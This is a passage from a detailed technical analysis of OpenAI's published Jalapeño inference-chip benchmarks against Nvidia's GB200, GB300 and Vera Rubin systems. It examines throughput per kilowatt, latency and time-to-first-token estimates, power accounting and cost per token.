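R1 has the largest ratio because, at the matched point, Jalapeño is running at less than a quarter of its top speed and can still serve a large batch. The difference between R1 and Kimi is harder to explain. The models have similar designs, GB300's throughput at the matched point is nearly the same on both, and Jalapeño's peaks differ by only 8 per cent. Yet Jalapeño processes 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt on R1 at 169 tokens per second per user, and only 6,744 on Kimi at 182. OpenAI may have tuned the middle of the R1 curve more thoroughly, in which case better software could raise the Kimi ratio well above 56. The R1 ratio also excludes MTP, and including it would reduce the ratio to under four.

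Jalapeño's throughput per kilowatt must also fall sharply at the end of its curve. If its fastest GPT-OSS run served one user on eight chips, which OpenAI doesn't confirm, it processed about 1,440 tokens per second per kilowatt, less than 2 per cent of its peak. Jalapeño's advantage is that the drop comes near 1,459 tokens per second per user, while the GB300's comes near 535.

Comparing speeds at the same throughput gives a more stable result. Jalapeño reaches 22,935 tokens per second per kilowatt at 535 tokens per second per user. Interpolating linearly between the public GB200 points at 155 and 243 tokens per second per user gives a speed of about 193 at that throughput. At equal throughput per kilowatt, each Jalapeño user therefore gets tokens about 2.8 times as fast. This is close to the ratio of 2.7 between the minimum TBTs, and unlike with the 53.7 figure, removing the last point from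 GB200's curve would barely change it.

Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño at more than nine times the next-best chip at 100 tokens per second per user, in the middle of the Kimi curve. They presumably mean throughput per megawatt. Their power figures include more than the chips, so the number isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, but it suggests how quickly the lead grows, from about 1.5 times at peak to over 9 times at 100 tokens per second and 56 times at 182.

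### Who should care about the matched-speed ratio

The 53.7 figure is relevant to a buyer whose product needs about 535 tokens per second per user on a model like GPT-OSS. With the power GB200 uses to serve one user at that speed, Jalapeño could serve roughly 54, assuming requests take about the same time on both. GB200 has no result above 535 in this test, so no ratio exists there, and a buyer who needs a higher speed would need to know only what Jalapeño costs at that speed.

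There is some demand for such speeds. SemiAnalysis cites the "fast modes" that AI companies sell at a premium, as well as real-time assistants and voice systems that listen and speak at the same time. Xiaomi and Z.ai already run faster versions of their models on TileRT, which sacrifices throughput for speed. Speed also matters for agents because they work through many steps in sequence, and a person may be waiting for the result.

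Most use is much slower. In February 2026, Patel and colleagues found that a typical company selling access to DeepSeek R1 through the marketplace OpenRouter gave each user about 35 tokens per second, while OpenAI's matched speed for R1 is nearly five times that. For an operator serving users at 35 tokens per second, the peak ratio of 1.7 is a much better guide than the ratio of 104, though the peak may not fall at exactly that speed.

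OpenAI may intend to change what customers expect. It says Jalapeño will allow "ultra-fast-mode" service at the efficiency that earlier systems had in fast mode. If OpenAI can offer several hundred tokens per second at an ordinary price, more people will probably use the service. That would make the middle of Jalapeño's curve commercially important, but the published numbers give the least information about that part.

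### Checking the latencies

End-to-end latency is roughly TTFT plus one TBT for each output token after the first, so readers can check the latency figures against the TBT figures.

For GB200 on GPT-OSS, a full 1,024-token answer would take 1,023 × 1.87 ms, or 1.91 seconds, after the first token, but the published latency for the entire request is only 1.80 seconds. Full-length answers on GB300 would also exceed the published latencies, taking 6.04 seconds on R1 and 5.61 on Kimi, compared with the published 5.99 and 5.31.

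One might suppose that OpenAI took the latency and the TBT from different runs. That alone can't explain the mismatch, because 1.87 ms is GB200's shortest TBT and any other run would have taken even longer to write 1,024 tokens. The answers must have been shorter on average, as the benchmark's random lengths imply. (Mixing averages and medians could also shift the numbers slightly.)

Older results support this explanation. Multiplying latency by tokens per second gives an upper limit on the length of an answer, which is close to the true length when the wait for the first token is a small part of the latency. In the files that asb processed, eight B200 GPUs running R1 with nominal answers of 8,192 tokens took 55.5 seconds at 131.1 tokens per second. The product is about 7,280 tokens, or 89 per cent of the nominal length.

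With an average answer of about 920 tokens, the published figures give rough estimates of TTFT, which OpenAI doesn't report.

| Model and system | Published latency | Time to write the rest of the answer (estimate) | TTFT (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS, Jalapeño | 1.03 s | 0.63 s | 0.40 s |
| GPT-OSS, GB200 | 1.80 s | 1.72 s | 0.08 s |
| R1, Jalapeño | 1.65 s | 1.31 s | 0.34 s |
| R1, GB300 | 5.99 s | 5.43 s | 0.56 s |
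| Kimi, Jalapeño | 1.56 s | 1.33 s | 0.23 s |
| Kimi, GB300 | 5.31 s | 5.04 s | 0.27 s |

The GB300 estimates are the least certain. If the answers in a run were ten tokens longer or shorter than assumed, the estimate would change by about 0.06 seconds for GB300, 0.02 for GB200 and 0.01 for Jalapeño. The method also assumes that each system's latency and TBT come from the same run. If they don't, the TTFT in the run with the lowest latency was shorter than the table shows.

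The most surprising result is for GPT-OSS, where GB200 appears to produce its first token about five times sooner than Jalapeño. GB200 is faster whatever the exact length of the answers. Its TTFT would be 0.27 seconds even if its answers averaged the minimum of 819 tokens, while Jalapeño's would be 0.33 seconds even if its answers averaged the maximum of 1,024. This assumes that each pair of figures comes from one run.

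This explains why Jalapeño leads by 2.7 times in TBT on GPT-OSS but by only 1.7 times in latency. With GB200's estimated TTFT, Jalapeño would have finished in about 0.71 seconds and led by 2.5 times. It also means the result depends on the length of the answer. On these estimates, GB200 would finish first on answers shorter than about 270 tokens. At 444 tokens, the median in SemiAnalysis's agent test, Jalapeño would lead by about 1.3 times if the prompts were the same length as here.

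Computation alone can't account for a TTFT of 0.40 seconds. Passing 7,370 tokens through GPT-OSS's 5.1 billion active parameters takes about 75 trillion operations, leaving out attention, which one Jalapeño chip could do in under 6 milliseconds at its rated peak. Most of the wait probably comes from software that OpenAI had not yet tuned for this case. That would fit OpenAI's priorities, since it designs for the time to the last token and, ServeTheHome reports, doesn't prioritize the time to the first. This makes sense for an agent that needs the complete answer before it can act, but a person reading a chatbot's reply as it appears would also notice the wait for the first token.

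Another InferenceX measure, "E2E Normalized Interactivity", also shows the effect. SemiAnalysis calculates it by dividing the number of output tokens by the end-to-end latency. Jalapeño's 1,459 tokens per second on GPT-OSS falls to about 890 by this measure, while GB200's 535 falls only to about 510.

It is unclear from the latency figures whether Jalapeño also generated shorter answers, because its estimated TTFTs remain positive even with 1,024-token answers. If its answers were full length, Jalapeño did about 11 per cent more decoding per request than the Nvidia systems, and the published ratios slightly understate its lead.

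### The unexplained 2.1

OpenAI claims 2.1 to 4.1 times higher performance on highly interactive workloads. The 4.1 matches the TBT ratio for R1, but nothing in the appendix matches the 2.1, and the smallest TBT ratio there is 2.7.

The 2.1 figure may come from the separate R1 test in which GB300 used MTP. ServeTheHome's account of that test gives no TBT ratio, but Jalapeño's 700 tokens per second per user would be 2.1 times GB300's speed if GB300 reached about 333 with MTP. This is plausible because GB300's public curve extends to at least 312. Including the MTP test wouldn't change the other two headline ranges, which already contain the test's ratios of 1.5 and 2.2.

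A misprint is just as plausible. If OpenAI meant to write 2.7, the range would exactly match the TBT ratios in the appendix. Neither explanation has been confirmed. Readers who need a figure backed by published values can use 2.7 to 4.1, as long as they describe it as a ratio of token speeds with MTP off on both sides.

### Missing figures, and how to recompute the rest

OpenAI gives one latency per system and model and doesn't specify whether it is a mean or a median. It publishes no tail latency, which is the latency of the slowest requests. InferenceX records one such measure, the 99th-percentile TTFT, which only 1% of requests exceed.

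Slow requests matter particularly for agents. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a long delay, an agent that takes 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of hitting at least one long delay. OpenAI argues that delays compound over an agent's task, so the omission leaves a gap in its case for the chip.

Measuring tail latency would also test the decision to run prefill and decode on the same chips, because an average TBT could hide the pauses that new prompts cause. The published latencies wouldn't show these pauses either, because they almost certainly come from runs with one or a few users. The most useful addition would be the 99th-percentile TTFT and TBT near peak throughput, both on Jalapeño and on an Nvidia system with separate pools for prefill and decode.

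Anyone can recompute the Nvidia half of the table by first filtering the public runs as for the R1 baseline. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX API reference* describes a public interface that requires no login, and its sample record includes median TTFT, median time per output token, throughput per GPU and the number of GPUs assigned to each phase. Three steps remain after the filtering.

1. Divide the highest total throughput per GPU by 1.2 for GB200 or 1.4 for GB300. This is the peak.
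2. Find the run with the shortest time per output token and divide its throughput per GPU by the same power rating. The result should be close to 427 for GPT-OSS, 118 for R1 or 120 for Kimi.
3. Move to the next-fastest run and repeat step 2, to see how sharply the throughput changes near the end of the curve.

It helps to check before step 1 that the throughput field includes prompt tokens. Concurrency multiplied by speed per user gives an upper limit on the whole system's output throughput, and in 8k/1k the total throughput should be about nine times the actual output. OpenAI's appendix doesn't include the last step. For Jalapeño, that step requires the individual runs, or at least a careful reading of OpenAI's charts at several speeds below Nvidia's maximum.

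## Dividing by power: chip rating, measured draw and whole system

Each throughput figure in OpenAI's appendix is the speed per chip divided by the chip package's thermal design power (TDP). TDP is the heat that cooling must be able to remove from the package under sustained load, so it is roughly the most power the package will draw for long. OpenAI uses 0.7 kilowatts for Jalapeño, 1.2 for GB200 and 1.4 for GB300. Because GB300's TDP is twice Jalapeño's, dividing by it doubles every ratio of Jalapeño's throughput to GB300's. On GPT-OSS, where the comparison is with GB200, the division multiplies the ratio by 1.7. The latency and TBT ratios don't involve power, so the choice of power figure doesn't affect them.

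OpenAI says it used published ratings to compare the systems consistently. Anyone can look up a rating, and OpenAI could apply it to Nvidia runs it hadn't carried out itself. But chipmakers have some freedom in setting ratings. Shan and colleagues give a range of 900 to 1,150 watts for each compute die of Rubin, Nvidia's next chip, depending on how it is configured. Rating the same Jalapeño chip at 900 watts would have reduced its lead on R1 from 1.7 times to 1.3.

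### Why power is the constraint

An operator can add GPUs much faster than it can add electricity. The grid connection, cooling plant and backup generators limit how much power a site can use, and grid upgrades often finish after the building and chips are ready. Shan and colleagues point to xAI's Colossus 2, which relies heavily on on-site generators because its grid connection lags behind. With a fixed power supply, the only way to produce more tokens is to get more from each watt. At their peak rates on R1, Jalapeño chips with a combined power rating of 10 megawatts would process about 196 million tokens per second, and GB300 chips with the same combined rating would process about 118 million.

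Nvidia would find it hard to object to this metric, because it accepts the same reasoning. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said at the Computex trade show in 2026 that for a site with a gigawatt of power, "throughput per watt is revenue". Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* makes the same case.

Because a watt is one joule per second, the same scores can be converted to tokens per joule. Jalapeño's peak of 19,641 tokens per second per kilowatt on R1 is 19.6 tokens per joule, compared with 11.8 for GB300. An average request in this scenario, with about 8,290 tokens, would use about 420 joules on Jalapeño and 700 on GB300. These figures would match the chips' actual energy use only if both drew exactly their rated power throughout the test.

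### What a rating leaves out

The chips almost certainly did not draw exactly their rated thermal design power (TDP). O'Reilly's *Balancing Cost, Power, and AI Performance* describes TDP as a maximum, notes that actual draw varies, and advises engineers to always use measured power when calculating efficiency.

The gap between rated and actual power probably also changes along the curve. A chip serving one user spends much of its time waiting for memory or for messages from other chips, and it usually draws less power while waiting. OpenAI divides by the same rating at every point. This matters most for its largest ratio, the 104-fold lead on R1 at GB300's fastest speed. If GB300 drew half its rating there while Jalapeño, with many users to serve, drew 550 watts, the lead per watt actually used would fall to about 66-fold, which is still very large.

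A package rating also excludes the power used by the host computers that feed the chips, the switches that connect them, and the equipment that cools the building and converts the incoming power. For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Tokens per megawatt* calls chip TDP less useful for planning a facility.

### The result per package

Multiplying OpenAI's scores by the ratings gives the peak throughput of one package, in input and output tokens per second.

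| | Jalapeño | Nvidia | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (GB200) | 59,814 | 53,952 | Jalapeño by 11% |
| DeepSeek R1 (GB300) | 13,749 | 16,493 | GB300 by 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 (GB300) | 12,737 | 16,607 | GB300 by 30% |

TechRadar called GB300 "a much more powerful chip in all tests" and put its lead per package at 20 to 25 per cent. That range is slightly too narrow, since the lead on Kimi is 30 per cent. The claim about "all tests" is also wrong, because OpenAI used GB200 for the GPT-OSS comparison and Jalapeño came out ahead per package.

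In the published numbers, GB300 is the more productive package only on two models, and only when both systems are heavily loaded. At the fastest speed GB300 reached on R1, 169 tokens per second per user, a Jalapeño package processed about 8,580 tokens per second and a GB300 package about 165. Jalapeño's lead there is 104 times when throughput is divided by rated power and 52 times when it is compared per package.

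TechRadar also accuses OpenAI of some cherry-picking in reporting ratios per kilowatt. That choice does help Jalapeño, turning two per-package losses at peak throughput into wins. But comparing by package favors GB300, whose package contains two large compute dies to Jalapeño's one. Counting by die would put Jalapeño well ahead on all three models. Throughput per package matters to a buyer who can get only a limited number of packages or who pays by the package. Shan and colleagues say OpenAI is short of power, and for a company in that position, throughput per watt is the right starting point.

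### The measured 550 watts

OpenAI says Jalapeño's sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts, 79 per cent of its rating, on the workloads it tested. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (2026), an article on the German technology site ComputerBase, says this makes the chip's performance per watt even better. The article also describes 550 watts or less as the average draw, whereas OpenAI gives 550 watts as the maximum sustained draw.

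It is tempting to put 550 watts into the calculation. Jalapeño's peak lead on R1 would rise from 1.7 times to 2.1, and its lead on GPT-OSS from 1.9 to 2.4. But this would divide one system by what it used and the other by what it was allowed to use. A valid correction needs both:

ratio per measured watt = published ratio × (Nvidia's draw as a share of its rating ÷ Jalapeño's draw as a share of its rating)

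If GB300 also drew 79 per cent of its rating, about 1,100 watts, the published ratio would be right. If it drew 60 per cent, Jalapeño's lead on R1 would fall to about 1.3. If it drew all 1,400 watts, the lead would be 2.1.

By the same formula, even if Jalapeño drew its maximum of 550 watts, GB300 would have to average less than about 660 watts on R1 or 720 on Kimi to erase the lead. On GPT-OSS, GB200 would have to average less than about 500. Such low draw is unlikely, because these figures are around half the chips' ratings or less and the runs had enough prompts to keep the arithmetic units busy. Jalapeño's chip-level lead is therefore fairly safe, though its size is uncertain.

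Measurements might settle the size. SemiAnalysis attaches readings from the chips' power sensors to its public run pages, and according to its *Energy per token*, InferenceX also reports average power as a percentage of TDP. The formula needs that percentage for the GB300 runs. It may be missing, because SemiAnalysis withholds readings when the sensor data is invalid or when it is unclear which parts they cover. The raw files from July have also passed GitHub's 90-day limit.

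A proper comparison would need power readings for Jalapeño and the GB300 that cover the same parts, including the memory stacks, and the same stretch of the run. It would also need Jalapeño's average power draw at each point, because OpenAI gives only one power ceiling for all its workloads. Even then, the result would describe only the chips, not the whole system.

### Power for the whole system

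A Jalapeño system occupies two racks. One holds the 128 chips and eight trays of switches, and Shan and colleagues put its draw at 130 kilowatts. The other holds 16 host computers, each with two AMD processors. This second rack uses about 31 kilowatts "in production", although the operator has to provide capacity for 50. They round the total to 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. Jalapeño was not yet in service when they wrote, so the 31 kilowatts is presumably OpenAI's estimate.

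At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, Jalapeño keeps its peak lead only if each GB300 GPU, with its share of everything around it, needs more than a certain amount of power:

break-even power = 1.25 kW × (GB300 tokens per second per package ÷ Jalapeño tokens per second per package)

The result is about 1.50 kilowatts on R1 and 1.63 on Kimi. For GB200 on GPT-OSS it is 1.13 kilowatts, less than the rating of the chip alone.

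SemiAnalysis publishes estimates that clear all three thresholds. Its *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives all-in power of 2.12 kilowatts per chip, and its *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives 1.87. With these figures, Jalapeño's peak lead is 1.4 times on R1, 1.3 on Kimi and 1.7 on GPT-OSS. The lead is smaller than in OpenAI's version because a small chip needs proportionally more equipment around it. Hosts and switches add 79 per cent to Jalapeño's rated power, while everything outside the package adds 51 per cent to GB300's.

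The two sides don't count quite the same loads, however.

| Load | Jalapeño, 1.25 kW | GB300, 2.12 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator chips | included | included |
| Host processors | included at expected use | included as provisioned |
| Switches and network cards | included | included |
| Cooling and power conversion in the building | apparently left out | included |

The last row involves power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's total power to the power reaching its computing equipment. SemiAnalysis' *Power usage effectiveness* says the best modern AI facilities approach 1.1 or less, and that InferenceX's all-in figures include this overhead. The 160 kilowatts for Jalapeño appears to cover only the racks. The host rack is also counted at the lower of its two figures, whereas InferenceX uses provisioned power, the amount an operator must set aside.

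Correcting for both makes a big difference. The next table assumes a PUE of 1.1 and keeps SemiAnalysis's all-in figures for Nvidia in every row except the first.

| Power assigned to each Jalapeño chip | GPT-OSS | R1 | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 kW: chip rating, as OpenAI calculates it | 1.90 | 1.67 | 1.53 |
| 1.25 kW: both racks, hosts at 31 kW | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 1.38 kW: the same, plus building overhead | 1.51 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
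| 1.55 kW: hosts at 50 kW, plus building overhead | 1.34 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The last row comes closest to InferenceX's definition, and it shows Jalapeño with almost no lead on Kimi. The lead would disappear with a PUE of 1.16 instead of 1.1. However, the row may understate Jalapeño's advantage. The 128 chips account for only 90 of the chip rack's 130 kilowatts at their full rating, and for 70 at 550 watts each, so the 130 could already include spare capacity. If so, the true figure lies between the rows. Either way, OpenAI's range of 1.5 to 1.9 compares only the chips, and an operator planning a building should expect a smaller advantage at peak throughput.

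A 128-chip Jalapeño system would process about 1.76 million tokens per second on R1 if every chip ran at the peak rate, compared with 1.19 million for a GB300 rack. SemiAnalysis's all-in power figure for the GB300 rack is about 153 kilowatts, close to the Jalapeño system's 160 kilowatts before building overhead. The Jalapeño system takes up twice as many racks, which OpenAI can accept if floor space is not its constraint.

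The choice of power figure makes little difference at the fast end of the curve. Using 1.25 kilowatts for Jalapeño and the all-in figures for Nvidia lowers the matched-speed ratios from 104, 56 and 54 to about 88, 48 and 47.

### SemiAnalysis's chart per megawatt

SemiAnalysis's main Jalapeño chart shows performance per "all-in utility megawatt", a megawatt supplied to the whole site. Unlike OpenAI's chip ratings, this measure includes power for hosts, networking, cooling and power delivery, which reduces Jalapeño's lead. Shan and colleagues report that Jalapeño still beats Nvidia's Blackwell chips in "almost all scenarios", although the competing chips in the chart use MTP and Jalapeño doesn't.

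The "almost" is plausible. In OpenAI's separate R1 test against GB300 with MTP, Jalapeño's peak throughput per rated kilowatt was about 1.5 times GB300's. Per kilowatt of whole-system power, the ratio falls to about 1.3 with the 160-kilowatt figure, and the two systems are practically tied with the strictest figure. SemiAnalysis's chart is good evidence for Jalapeño's advantage at higher speeds per user, where the margins are wide, but weaker evidence for a lead at peak throughput, where the result depends on a few hundred watts of estimated overhead.

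SemiAnalysis estimates all-in power from its own model of data centres and applies the same PUE to every liquid-cooled chip (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*). This keeps differences between buildings out of the comparison, but it also ignores any real difference in how much cooling the systems need.

In the GPT-OSS results, Shan and colleagues put Jalapeño's throughput per megawatt at more than 50 times GB200's at the point where GB200 serves one user, but OpenAI's numbers give a ratio of only 31 per package. If SemiAnalysis assigned each GB200 chip the usual 1.87 kilowatts, it would have to assign each Jalapeño chip less than 1.17 to get a ratio above 50, yet its own rack figures imply 1.25. Dividing by chip ratings gives 53.7, so the GPT-OSS chart may use OpenAI's denominator with a different unit on the axis.

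Where InferenceX offers both throughput per chip and throughput per megawatt, a reader can check which power figure a chart uses. Dividing the first by the second for any point gives the power assigned to each chip, in megawatts. GB300 should come out at 0.00212. If Jalapeño comes out at 0.0007, the chart uses the package rating; a figure between about 0.00125 and 0.00155 would indicate the whole system. Both throughputs must count the same tokens and the same chips. In charts of output tokens alone, InferenceX leaves the prefill GPUs out of both the chip count and the power, and Ibarra and colleagues had to add them back before comparing its results with CoreWeave's.

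## Whether Vera Rubin was the right rival

OpenAI compared Jalapeño with Nvidia's Blackwell systems, although their successor, Vera Rubin NVL72, was already starting to reach customers. Newer results make Rubin look much stronger. In November 2026, NVIDIA (2026) reported that Rubin processed over 10 times as many tokens per kilowatt as GB300 on Kimi K3. No one appears to have run Jalapeño on that test. Jalapeño and Rubin both have results only for DeepSeek R1 in the 8k/1k scenario, where Jalapeño is probably well ahead at high speeds per user, but the published figures don't show a lead under heavy load.

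### The newest Rubin results

The November result comes from MLPerf Endpoints, an industry benchmark that replays requests from coding and business agents. Nvidia compared runs in which each user received at least 50 tokens per second, including the wait for the first token in that rate.

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
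| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

Rubin's lead over GB300 is about 11 times, but this ratio has the same weakness as OpenAI's ratio of 104. GB300 was serving only one request per GPU, so it was probably near the end of its curve, where throughput falls sharply. Its power figure of 60 kilowatts is also odd, because it comes to 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, less than the chip's own rating of 1.4 kilowatts. With SemiAnalysis's whole-system figure of 2.12 kilowatts per GB300, Rubin's lead would grow to about 19 times. The benchmark's organisers had verified the GB300 result, but the Rubin result was still provisional when Nvidia published it.

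On 24 August, the day before OpenAI's talk, Nvidia previewed Rubin's results on AgentX, SemiAnalysis's coding-agent test. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports that Rubin delivers up to 30 times GB300's throughput per megawatt on DeepSeek V4 Pro, at up to 35 times lower cost per token. The 30x figure applies at 160 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results. SemiAnalysis's *InferenceX* now lists a later article titled "Rubin NVL72 Agentic Inference: 67x better Performance per Dollar". The title doesn't identify the baseline, so the 67x figure can't be compared with Nvidia's 35x.

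These results strengthen the case for testing Jalapeño against Rubin, but they can't be combined with OpenAI's to compare the two chips, because Rubin's 30-fold lead over GB300 was on long agent sessions and Jalapeño's 1.7-fold lead was on short requests to a different model.

### The objection and the reply

Shan and colleagues called the comparison with Blackwell "somewhat incomplete and unfair". A new chip built only for inference ought to beat Blackwell, and Jalapeño belongs to the same generation as Rubin. Both use HBM4 memory, and their compute dies are similar in size and are made on the same TSMC process. Nvidia sent its design for manufacture in October 2025, and OpenAI did so in November.

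The specifications show how much harder Rubin is to beat than GB300. The table shows each package's peak figures divided by its power rating. Rubin's figures are given as a range because Nvidia offers it at different power levels.

| | Jalapeño | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated power per package | 0.7 kW | 1.8 to 2.3 kW | 1.4 kW |
| Four-bit operations per second, per kW | 19 quadrillion | 15 to 19 quadrillion | 11 quadrillion |
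| Memory bandwidth per kW | 22 TB/s | 10 to 12 TB/s | 6 TB/s |

Jalapeño has nearly four times the bandwidth per watt of GB300 but only about twice that of Rubin. Its advantage over Rubin in arithmetic is between zero and about 25%. Arithmetic matters most in a heavily loaded 8k/1k run, so Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput would probably shrink or disappear against Rubin.

Rubin was also closer to market than Jalapeño. CoreWeave, a cloud company, had a Rubin rack running in early June 2026, and by August Nvidia said the system was in full production. OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues expect Jalapeño production to increase gradually during 2027, with most of that year's chips arriving near the end of the year.

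In OpenAI's defence, GB200 and GB300 were on sale and had public InferenceX curves, while Rubin had no public curves when OpenAI took its July data. Nvidia also uses GB300 as the baseline for Rubin. OpenAI itself acknowledged the missing Rubin test as a caveat, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*.

The defence is good but incomplete. CoreWeave had published Rubin results on R1 in the same scenario a month before the talk, and OpenAI could have shown them with a warning, as SemiAnalysis did. GB300 was a reasonable choice for measuring what Jalapeño could do in August 2026, but it is a poor guide to the competition Jalapeño will face when it ships in volume.

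### The July results, and what "5.4 times" refers to

CoreWeave ran R1 with four-bit weights, multi-token prediction (MTP) and separate pools for prefill and decode. It reported that Rubin produced 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200. Ibarra and colleagues at SemiAnalysis analysed the results but did not verify them. They noted that the Rubin rack was a pre-production sample from Dell, with no network linking it to other racks, and that the GB200 results dated from 2025. They replaced the GB200 baseline with SemiAnalysis's own July 2026 data, converted to CoreWeave's way of counting power.

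SemiAnalysis says in its introduction that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of "GB200 NVL72 today", and an FAQ it added to the article specifies GB200 on July 2026 software. But in the body of the article, the 5.4 is Rubin's advantage over GB300 at 300 tokens per second per user, a speed GB200 can't reach.

The article's cost figures suggest that the body is right. Against the 2025 GB200 results, Rubin's lead is about 10 times per megawatt and 8 times per dollar at one speed, and about 6 times per megawatt and 5 times per dollar at another, so its lead per megawatt is about 1.2 times its lead per dollar. Against the July 2026 GB200 results, Rubin's lead per dollar is about 3 times between 200 tokens per second per user and 250, where GB200's curve ends. At the same ratio, its lead per megawatt would be under 4 times. The middle column below applies this conversion.

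| Tokens per second per user | Rubin ÷ GB300, July 2026 | Rubin ÷ GB200, July 2026 (estimate) | Rubin ÷ GB200, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 | near 2 | about 1.8 | under 3 at low speeds |
| 150 | between 2 and 4 | between 1.8 and 3.7 | about 10 |
| 200 | about 4 | about 3.7 | about 6 |
| 300 | 5.4 | GB200 can't reach it | GB200 can't reach it |

Shan and colleagues repeat the 5.4 times figure as Jalapeño's lead over GB200 when they argue that Rubin is the proper rival. "About 2 to 4 times GB300" is a better figure for most of the curve. Ibarra and colleagues themselves attribute the 5.4 to comparing against GB300 at its last, barely usable operating point.

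### Jalapeño against Rubin

Shan and colleagues compared Jalapeño's August results with Rubin's July results and found that Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt. They consider this especially impressive because Rubin used multi-token prediction (MTP), while Jalapeño generated one token per pass. They show the result in a chart but don't state the margin.

OpenAI's figures allow a rough check, because both chips can be compared with GB300 with MTP on R1. The table uses whole-system power, at 1.25 kilowatts per Jalapeño chip. The last column instead uses 1.55 kilowatts, which includes building overhead and the full capacity set aside for host computers.

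| Operating point | Rubin ÷ GB300 | Jalapeño ÷ GB300 | Jalapeño ÷ GB300, strict power figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy load | near 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.0 |
| About 167 tokens/s per user | between 2 and 4 | about 3.1 | about 2.5 |

On these numbers Rubin is ahead under heavy load, which contradicts SemiAnalysis's finding if that finding covers the whole curve. The power figure may explain the contradiction. If the chart used only the 0.7-kilowatt chip rating for Jalapeño but whole-system power for Rubin, Jalapeño's 1.3 would become about 2.3, just above Rubin. SemiAnalysis's GPT-OSS chart appears to use the chip rating, so this one may too. Alternatively, Shan and colleagues may have had newer Jalapeño runs, or meant only the faster part of the curve.

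Another set of results puts the two closer together. NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* includes preview Rubin scores on R1 from MLPerf Inference v6.1, which uses a fixed set of questions and requires accurate answers. Dividing each total by the number of GPUs gives these figures:

| Latency limit | Rubin, tokens/s per GPU | GB300, tokens/s per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
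| None | 16,435 | 9,393 | 1.7 |
| 80 ms per token | 16,332 | 7,042 | 2.3 |
| 15 ms per token | 9,066 | 3,612 | 2.5 |

SemiAnalysis's July figures imply about 3.4 kilowatts of whole-system power per Rubin GPU. Dividing by power reduces the three ratios to about 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6. Jalapeño's heavy-load lead of 1.0 to 1.3 over GB300 is near the lower end of that range. The requests differ from those in 8k/1k, so this comparison only hints that neither chip has a large advantage when fully loaded.

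At high speeds the evidence favours Jalapeño. Rubin produced 96,446 output tokens per second per megawatt at 300 tokens per second per user, which is 43 per cent of Jalapeño's maximum speed on R1. At 1.25 kilowatts per chip, Jalapeño would match Rubin's output if it kept 8 per cent of its peak R1 throughput at that speed. For comparison, on GPT-OSS it kept 27 per cent of its peak throughput at 37 per cent of its maximum speed. Jalapeño also reached 700 tokens per second per user, twice the highest speed for which Ibarra and colleagues give a Rubin result.

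### Matching systems by software maturity

Software for a new chip improves quickly, so comparing its first results with those of a well-tuned rival can understate the new chip's performance. Shan and colleagues try to correct for this by comparing systems at a similar stage, using results from August 2026 for Jalapeño, July 2026 for Rubin and 2025 for GB200. A month earlier, Ibarra and colleagues, including Shan, had instead written that benchmark figures should come from the same period, and preferred the July 2026 Blackwell results for anyone buying capacity now.

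The choice of baseline date matters little for comparing Jalapeño with Rubin, because their results are only about five weeks apart and both come from early hardware, but it greatly affects comparisons with GB200. At 150 tokens per second per user, Rubin's lead over GB200 is about 10 times with the 2025 baseline and less than 4 times with the July 2026 one. By that measure, GB200 became at least 2.7 times as productive in about a year, mostly through software. Any lead over the 2025 baseline therefore includes all the gains GB200 owners have received since then.

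Chips of the same age can also differ in how mature their software is. Rubin can run the low-level code written for Blackwell, so its engineers started with software that others had tuned on R1 for more than a year. Blackwell's engineers had no such head start, because code for the previous generation, Hopper, didn't run on it. OpenAI started from scratch, though its coding agent wrote much of the code. Shan and colleagues conclude that OpenAI has brought up its software faster than Nvidia. That is plausible, but it is a judgement about two engineering teams, and matching chips by age can't separate software quality from chip quality.

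The method is useful for judging a design's potential, but much less useful to a buyer, who has to choose between the systems available on a particular date. In August 2026 the choice was between a mature GB300 and an early Rubin. By late 2027, when Jalapeño should arrive in quantity, Rubin will have had more than a year of further tuning. If Rubin improved as much as GB200 did at 150 tokens per second per user, it would overtake today's Jalapeño results at that speed. Jalapeño would improve too, with a second silicon version and MTP still to come, so the July and August results are weak evidence of which will lead.

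Unlike an ordinary buyer, OpenAI doesn't have to choose between Jalapeño and Rubin. Richard Ho, its hardware chief, told reporters that "we continue to need a lot of Nvidia", according to TNW. Jalapeño can't train models, but Rubin can handle both training and inference, so an operator can move Rubin racks between the two as demand changes. No inference benchmark measures that advantage. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia led every test in the latest MLPerf training round.

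### Cost per token

Performance per dollar includes the price of the equipment as well as its electricity and data-centre costs:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost per chip ÷ (tokens per second per chip × 3,600) × 1,000,000

Ibarra and colleagues estimate that owning and running a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour, compared with $2.36 for GB300 and $1.84 for GB200. At 350 tokens per second per user, they put Rubin's cost at $4.18 per million output tokens, which works out to about 237 tokens per second per GPU. At speeds up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin's cost per token is about two-thirds of GB200's, a modest gain for a new generation.

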